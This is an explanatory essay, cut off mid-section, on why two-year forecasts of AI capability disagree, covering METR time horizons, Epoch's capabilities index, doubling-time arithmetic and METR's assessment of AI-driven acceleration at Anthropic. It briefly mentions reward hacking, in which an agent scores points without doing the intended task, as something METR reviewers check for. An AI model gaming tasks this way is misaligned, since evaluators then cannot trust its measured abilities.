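# How much more capable AI systems will be in two years, and why forecasts disagree

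## What a two-year forecast predicts and how capability is measured

A short-range AI forecast is an estimate of what the leading AI systems will be able to do in a year or two. At the end of 2026, these estimates differ widely. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the recent speed-up in AI research keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence (AI well beyond the best human experts) within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at data on AI doing real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI is far weaker than such extrapolations imply and is improving much more slowly.

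The two essays appeared about two weeks apart and discuss some of the same publications. They differ partly because they disagree about the future and partly because they measure capability differently. Cotra starts from an index of test results, while Naam starts from the length of job that company staff can hand to an AI and get back finished.

### What "more capable" can mean

The most familiar kind of forecast predicts a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them. Scores are easy to check, but a benchmark can no longer measure much progress once models score near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model the company released in September 2026, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work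 out. A forecast of either score for 2028 would be nearly useless, because neither can rise much further.

A time horizon, roughly the length of task that an AI system can manage, has no such ceiling. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, restates a forecast from January 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had guessed that the longest horizon measured at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Anyone can later check whether a forecast in this form was wrong by a factor of two or a factor of ten.

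Companies tend to forecast named achievements. OpenAI is working towards "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028", a date inside the two-year window. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has met an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It is hard to judge whether such goals have been met, though they are easy to understand, since here the company both wrote the definition and took the measurements. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", poses the same problem. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the company believes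 the model likely marks the onset of AGI, but people who had forecast a date for AGI would still disagree about whether it had arrived.

Some forecasts concern the speed of AI research. The main public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data for the assessment. In Cotra's summary, capabilities at Anthropic rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. Forecasts of this rate affect all the others, because a change in the rate would make other predicted advances arrive earlier or later.

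Most people outside the field want to know how much useful work AI systems will do, and test scores are a poor guide to that. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A forecast of much higher scores by late 2028 is therefore consistent with only modest changes in most offices.

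### How METR computes a time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed half the time. An agent here is a model together with software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

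1. METR assembles a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a success criterion that a program can check. The version described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, has 228 of them.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two. Where it has no reliable times it uses estimates. That is the usual case for long tasks: of the 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, METR had measured times for only five.
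3. METR tries the new model on a small development set to find software that suits it, and then runs the agent six times on each task of a separate test set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the points without doing what the task intended.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the agent's success against the human time for each task.
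5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. The length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. Written out, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the fraction is one half.

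GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how much the choice of reliability matters. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reproduces METR's first figures for the model, which were a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the horizon more than fivefold. A curve through those two points gives the model about a 66% chance of success on a task that takes a human one hour, and about 26% on one that takes a full working day. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could swing the result.

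People often misread the time horizon. It does not measure how long an agent can run, since agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. Combining many small jobs does not lengthen the horizon either. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The long tasks it has in mind are more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes the next fault. A two-hour horizon also does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

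An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do a day of somebody's job. METR's human testers start each task without knowing the project, so they are comparable to new hires or freelancers, and someone who already knows the project would often be much quicker. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

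The estimates are rough. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, with a confidence interval of 117 to 480. Equal proportional increases in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that getting from three minutes to thirty was much easier for AI systems than getting from thirty minutes to five hours.

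### How an index puts many benchmarks on one scale

Researchers have often tested models released years apart on different benchmarks, because they replace old benchmarks with harder ones once models score near the maximum. A capabilities index makes these models comparable by fitting a single score to each model's results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview* and uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The statistics come from educational testing. If some pupils took exams A and B, and others took B and C, the results on exam B make it possible to compare a pupil who took only A with one who took only C.

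Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is its slope, meaning how sharply scores on it rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together, from the table of benchmark results and nothing else: the fit makes no use of release dates or of how much computing went into a model. To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends say little about where it stands.

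The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a forerunner of ARC-AGI-3) show the effect of slope. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but climbing from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A model with an index value of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. By the same equation, a model at 166, roughly the level of the leaders in autumn 2026, should score about 84% and 99%, so ARC-AGI can no longer distinguish between strong models, while WeirdML still can, a little.

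Epoch sets the scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. The scale has no meaningful zero, so it makes no sense to call a model at 165 ten per cent more capable than one at 150. Ten points near the top also may not represent as much improvement as ten points lower down. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units that represent equal amounts of improvement across its scale.

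Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, AECI, which METR used to find that progress at Anthropic had doubled. A short online profile titled *Epoch AI* describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of which are internal to Anthropic. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

### How developers make a model, and the three inputs to progress

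A language model is a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer has the model go through enormous amounts of existing text and other data, predicting each piece from what came before. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly, in the direction that would have made the errors smaller. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge and can imitate many kinds of writing, but it is not yet very good at completing long tasks.

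Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The developer builds RL environments, each with a set of tasks, a setting to act in, and a way of scoring attempts. One environment might contain a copy of a software project with a bug in it, a command line, and tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. OpenAI says both pretraining and RL went into GPT-6 Astra.

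Since RL depends on a score, it works most readily on checkable tasks, meaning those whose results can be scored quickly and reliably, usually by a program. Code either passes its tests or fails them, and many mathematics problems have a known answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that success in choosing a good research direction is ill-defined or slow to show itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent speed-up in AI progress on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks with less easily verified answers. Checkable tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Benchmarks therefore lean towards work on which training is easiest, and a forecaster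 who relies on them alone will tend to overestimate progress elsewhere.

Training compute and algorithms are two of the three main inputs to progress from one model to the next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it grows when a company buys more and better chips or runs them for longer. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, and Cotra reports that Anthropic has sometimes called such improvements "compute multipliers". Researchers call training compute multiplied by these improvements "effective compute". If a company used three times as many operations, and its new methods needed only a third as many for the same result, its effective compute would rise ninefold.

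The remaining input is data, both the text used in pretraining and the tasks used in RL. A developer can have more of it, better examples of the same skills, or examples of skills that were missing before. The contribution of data is hard to separate from that of algorithms. If cleaner text lets a model reach the same score with half the compute, the usual calculation counts the gain as algorithmic progress.

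### What the best systems could do in early December 2026

Any forecast for late 2028 has to start from the two public models that topped Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Their immediate predecessors had similar scores. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

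The leading systems had little room left to improve on many of the hardest tests made up of problems with checkable answers, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. They had more room to improve at operating ordinary computer programs. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests that skill, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model took about 40 minutes over each task, and the older one took about 75.

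Until the autumn, METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because its suite had too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on 20 November, gives new measurements from a suite that includes much longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on a report in The Information. In January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours.

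For its update, METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although they graded newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

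OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that staff delegated to them and that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is close to the 50% success rate METR uses to define its main time horizon, on tasks some ten to twenty times shorter than a working week. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on work assigned by employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to do and to check, and people disagree about how to interpret the gap. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for Anthropic, where METR found the doubled pace of progress, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

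## The view that the present trend will continue

The simplest way to forecast the AI systems of late 2028 is to take a measure of capability that has grown at a steady rate for years and assume it will keep growing at that rate. Forecasters can do this without predicting what the next advance will be. They base the assumption on the fact that measured growth has continued even though AI developers have changed their methods several times, and that people who expected a stall have so far been wrong.

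Steady growth here means multiplying by the same factor over equal periods of time. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is a multiplication, this growth is a straight line, and forecasters extend the line. They most often extend the trend in the time horizon, because the forecast is then in hours or weeks of human work.

### METR's measurements since March 2025

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025), the first paper in the series, used 170 tasks from two existing collections of research and software problems and a new set of very short problems. GPT-2, released in 2019, could do tasks that take a human a few seconds. GPT-4 could do tasks that take a human about five minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks that take nearly an hour in early 2025. The length of the longest tasks that AI systems could do had doubled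 about every seven months.

METR kept adding models to this version until November 2025. By then it covered 33 models, 17 of which had set a record on release, and the doubling time was 196 days (confidence interval 162 to 223 days). METR calls this seven months, although it is closer to six and a half.

METR also tried other curves on the data up to March 2025. A straight line on an ordinary scale and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, both fitted much worse than an exponential. METR does not use an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. If the data covered only the early part of such a curve, small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

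METR's January 2026 revision used 228 tasks, including 31 that take a human eight hours or more, up from 14. It re-estimated 14 models, 11 of which had set records. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for models released since 2024.

Part of this apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR had to reuse the old estimates for the three oldest models.

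The revised suite soon became too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken human contractors eight hours or less, and that much longer ones were now needed. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Cotra, it solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four reliably.

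Faisal, again drawing on The Information, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on the much longer tasks of the November 2026 update. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the update's title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and a horizon as long as GPT-6 Astra's, a working week, depends heavily on estimates of how long people would need. Still, the figures are roughly consistent. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and reaching a 40-hour week by September 2026 takes a doubling about every three and a half months, although the two horizons come from different task suites.

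### How well the growth rate holds up

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even where only a few people tried the task or none succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole analysis and also accounted for failed human attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

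This makes sense, since an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR's strongest testers tended to get the hardest tasks, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the true slope would differ from the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without data that METR has not released.

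The growth since 2023 may also overstate how fast AI systems are improving. Fithian found that tasks that take a human thirty minutes are hardly any harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. The best models moved through this range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so a rate calculated from 2023 includes some doublings in task length that required little improvement.

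However, growth did not slow afterwards. METR's revised estimates put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later, at 320, which is a doubling every 3.7 months. Fithian found that difficulty in this range rises almost in proportion to the number of doublings. The interval for Opus 4.5 is wide, from 170 to 729 minutes, but even its lower end implies a doubling time of about six months.

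### Whether other measures agree

A second series of time horizons comes from WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. Its creator had no money to pay people to attempt them, and asked four AI models to estimate how long a median researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five score levels on each task. Using these estimates, *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds that the horizon rose across ten successive record-holders, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It doubled every 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8. This is between METR's doubling times since 2023, which are 5.4 months on its old suite and 4.3 on the revised one.

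The weak point is the time estimates, on which the four models sometimes disagreed by more than a factor of ten. The creator also estimated times for three of the tasks, and these were three to eight times lower than the models' estimates. Rescaling everything to match those three tasks makes the horizons much shorter but only lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months. I would not call WeirdML a fully independent check, since METR supports it, but its tasks and its source of human times both differ from METR's.

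In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in four measures: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, and compared how well each curve predicted the next six months when fitted only to earlier data.

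On the first three measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which developers train with RL to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch does not commit to an exact growth rate.

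WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five submissions and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not targeted. However, Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. All four measures kept rising, which gives some support to the view that growth will continue, but the faster rate may apply only to the kinds of work developers have trained for most heavily.

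METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different absolute levels. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026), notes that METR also found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its suite. An AI system may therefore be years behind at some kinds of work but improving at them about as quickly as at others.

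### What the growth rates imply for 2028

If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows over 24 months by a factor of

2^(24/d)

With a doubling time of d = 7 months, the exponent over two years is about 3.4 and the growth factor is about 11. With d = 3.6 months, the exponent is about 6.7 and the factor is about 102. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so a disagreement of a few months over the doubling time changes the forecast a lot.

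The table applies four doubling times to two starting points from September 2026. One is GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about a working week, taken as 40 hours. The other is the 80% horizon, which 80,000 Hours puts at three hours on METR's suite.

| Doubling time | Period or source of the rate | Growth in 24 months | 50% horizon in September 2028 | 80% horizon in September 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
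| 7 months | Since 2019 | 11-fold | 11 weeks (2.5 months) | 4 working days |
| 4.8 months | WeirdML, since 2023 | 32-fold | 32 weeks (7 months) | 2.4 weeks |
| 4.3 months | Since 2023, revised suite | 48-fold | 48 weeks (11 months) | 3.6 weeks |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 102-fold | 102 weeks (2 years) | 7.6 weeks |

Even a single growth rate has large statistical uncertainty. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, corresponds to between 23-fold and 114-fold growth over two years. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less. If the true horizon today were 2.3 times shorter than the estimate, growth at one doubling every 3.6 months would make up the difference in a little over four months.

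The choice of reliability level matters more than the table suggests, because the 80% horizon seems to have grown more slowly recently. It was 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and three hours in September 2026, which implies a doubling time of about four and a half months, or nearly six if the revised suite would have raised GPT-5's 80% figure as much as it raised the 50% one. At five months per doubling, three hours becomes about two working weeks by September 2028. A system that could finish two weeks of well-specified work for a developer four times out of five would be very useful, but a much less dramatic advance than the two-year horizon in the table's last row.

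In early 2026, AI agents could already do some long software projects. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler for the C programming language, or converted a large game to run on another system. These jobs would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the jobs were unusually well specified, but the agents did better than one would expect from their measured horizons.

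The longest horizons in the table may be impossible to check directly, because measuring a two-year horizon the way METR measured a one-hour horizon would require paying skilled people to spend two years on each task.

### Whether the growth can last

A trend line describes growth but doesn't explain what caused it. If the fast growth since 2024 came from something that developers could do only once, extending the trend from those years is a mistake, however well the line fits the data.

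The most obvious candidate is the first large increase in RL. In 2024, RL took up a tiny share of training compute, so a developer could multiply the compute used for RL many times without spending much more in total. According to 80,000 Hours, RL accounted for the majority of training compute by October 2026. From then on, spending on RL can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget.

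*METR Time Horizons*, an outside commentator's essay on METR's January revision, based a forecast on this argument. It estimated that the time horizons of recent models were doubling every three and a half months, and predicted that growth would slow during 2026 and 2027 until it returned to one doubling every seven months. The gains already made would remain. Two years at the faster pace leave horizons about ten times longer than two years at the slower one, a difference equal to two extra years of progress on the old trend. The essay also mentioned the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that recent gains came mainly from letting models use more computing power on each answer, which would similarly run into cost limits.

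By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in the 50% horizon, but it might still come within the two-year window. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months until September 2027 and every seven months for the year after, it grows about 33-fold over the two years. Starting from one working week, it would reach a little under eight months of human work, roughly a third of what the uninterrupted trend would give and three times what the old trend would.

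People who expect the trend to hold reply that earlier sources of growth also ran out. In 2024 many observers thought progress was slowing because ever larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, but reasoning models arrived the same year. 80,000 Hours argues that researchers start looking for a new method when they see an old one bringing diminishing returns. As long as the computing power and the number of people devoted to the search keep growing, researchers should keep finding new methods, as they have every year or two in recent years. 80,000 Hours expects that growth to continue until at least 2028 and to meet serious bottlenecks around 2030, mostly after the two-year period considered here.

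Progress in 2025 fits this picture of many overlapping improvements fairly well. That August, after the release of GPT-5, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought that a great increase in RL might push the horizon to eight hours by then, but it was a little over two. Developers had greatly expanded RL and finished several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but no single model had jumped far ahead of the trend. The horizon passed eight hours about six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

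The reply explains why growth should continue better than it explains why growth should continue at a particular rate. Capabilities grew at one rate before reasoning models and another after, and a new method could sustain either. Progress could also slow for a year after one method is exhausted and before the next arrives. That slow year would hardly show in a seven-year series, but it could take up half of a two-year forecast.

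Naam raises a different objection, that AI is much weaker at real work than on METR's tasks and is improving at it more slowly. If so, the trend could continue exactly as before and we would learn little from it about most jobs.

### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

80,000 Hours is the clearest advocate of extrapolation. It expects rapid progress for at least the next two years unless governments or companies agree to slow down or there is a major economic shock. It extends the growth since 2024 from the three-hour horizon at 80% reliability, and projects month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. The calculation is correct, since at four months per doubling, three hours becomes a working month in just under two years. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI might stay poor at ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context, in which case even much better systems would remain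 tools.

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that 50% horizons will reach about six months in early 2028 if the fast pace lasts through 2027, though it considers a slowdown more likely. Progress so far is consistent with that estimate. A horizon of one working week in September 2026, doubling every three and a half months, would reach about 24 weeks by January 2028.

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 shows how hard it is to choose between the two rates. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra chose a higher figure in case the recent pace was the better guide, but by March considered even that much too conservative.

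By the same arithmetic, the 50% horizon at the end of 2027 would be about one month of human work if it doubles every seven months, two and a half months if it doubles every 4.3 months, and four months if it doubles every 3.6 months. It would reach one year of human work in early 2030 at the slowest of these rates, in autumn 2028 at the middle one, and in late spring 2028 at the fastest. Naam describes influential forecasts in which, as early as 2027, AI systems complete tasks that take humans years. The horizon would not grow that long by then at any of these constant doubling times, so those forecasts require the growth rate to increase.

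## The view that AI will speed up its own development

AI systems now do part of the work of developing AI, which is the main reason to expect growth to exceed any constant rate. If their help brings better models sooner, and those models take on more of the work, progress may keep getting faster. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement. In its most extreme form, a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software at an increasing rate without needing more hardware.

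### The argument and its condition

The argument starts from the premise that AI does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes much of that code, while the engineer directs and reviews. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training a smaller model at OpenAI after receiving fairly vague instructions.

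The next premise is that AI's help with research makes models improve faster. More code does not guarantee faster improvement, because researchers also have to think of promising ideas and wait for chips to run experiments. The argument then repeats, with better models doing more of the research, including parts that earlier models could not do.

All of this could be true without progress accelerating for long, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Progress keeps speeding up only if each gain in research ability outweighs the growing difficulty of the next one. Suppose a company doubles its effective compute through better algorithms alone. This multiplies the research it can do in a month by e, and multiplies the research needed for the next doubling by d. Then

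time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d/e

If e is 3 and d is 2, each doubling takes two thirds as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes four and the third a little under three, and any number of doublings would fit into 18 months. No real process could continue that way indefinitely, but it could produce many doublings before it slowed. If e is 2 and d is 3, a six-month doubling is followed by one of nine months and then one of thirteen and a half, so progress slows down unless the company adds people or chips.

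*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The first two stages determine e, and the last determines d. Davidson thinks recent evidence makes the first stage look much stronger and the other two somewhat stronger, but still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even if progress does not keep accelerating.

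### What a faster pace does to a two-year forecast

At the old pace, two years bring two years of progress. At a constant double pace they bring four. If the pace starts at double and doubles again each year, it is 2 × 2^t after t years, and the total over two years is

∫₀² 2 × 2^t dt = 6 / ln 2 ≈ 8.7

years of progress at the old pace. About 2.9 of these come in the first year and 5.8 in the second, so the forecast depends mostly on whether the feedback lasts into the second year.

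The table converts these totals into time horizons, starting from one working week and using one doubling every seven months as the old pace.

| Pace compared with the old one | Years of old progress in two years | Growth in the horizon | 50% horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 | 11-fold | 11 weeks |
| 1.4 times throughout | 2.8 | 28-fold | 28 weeks |
| Double throughout | 4 | 116-fold | 2.2 years |
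| Triple throughout | 6 | about 1,250-fold | 24 years |
| Double at first, doubling each year | 8.7 | about 29,000-fold | more than 500 years |

The last row is better read as a forecast that, well before late 2028, AI systems will be too capable for this kind of test to measure, because a horizon of five centuries has no practical meaning.

At a constant doubled pace, time horizons would double every three and a half months, almost exactly the rate on METR's November 2026 tasks. Forecasters who extend the recent trend therefore already assume a doubled pace, and they disagree with believers in the feedback loop only about whether the pace will rise further. The match may be partly a coincidence, because time horizons began growing faster in 2024, before the acceleration that METR studied at Anthropic, which began in October 2025.

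### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment is the most direct public evidence that AI is speeding up AI progress. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to examine Anthropic's internal data, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR relies on donations and took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

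Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the data covered unreleased models, though METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

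The published estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimates that scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, the most recent year's progress would have taken roughly two years.

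The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Under other assumptions, including different ways of estimating task difficulty, METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Based on all its evidence, METR settled on about 2, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

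The comparison period may also make the recent year look unusually fast. It begins before the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI found to improve faster than non-reasoning models. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons the true acceleration could be smaller.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump in early 2026, with the same growth rate before and after. That explanation is much harder to defend given the models Anthropic has since released only to its staff, which outsiders cannot test. Those models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to METR's 1.9.

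METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

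The claim that AI caused the acceleration is harder to check than the acceleration itself. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

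Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. AECI is also limited because it mostly covers well-specified tasks, and models now score near the maximum on a growing number of Anthropic's benchmarks.

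Anthropic's own figures were similar. In a report published in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two times and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

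### How much faster researchers must be working

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra estimates that if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the growth of effective compute. They would have to improve two and a half times as fast if they previously supplied two thirds of that growth, and three times as fast if they supplied half.

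Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute are equally important:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^½ × (experiment compute)^½

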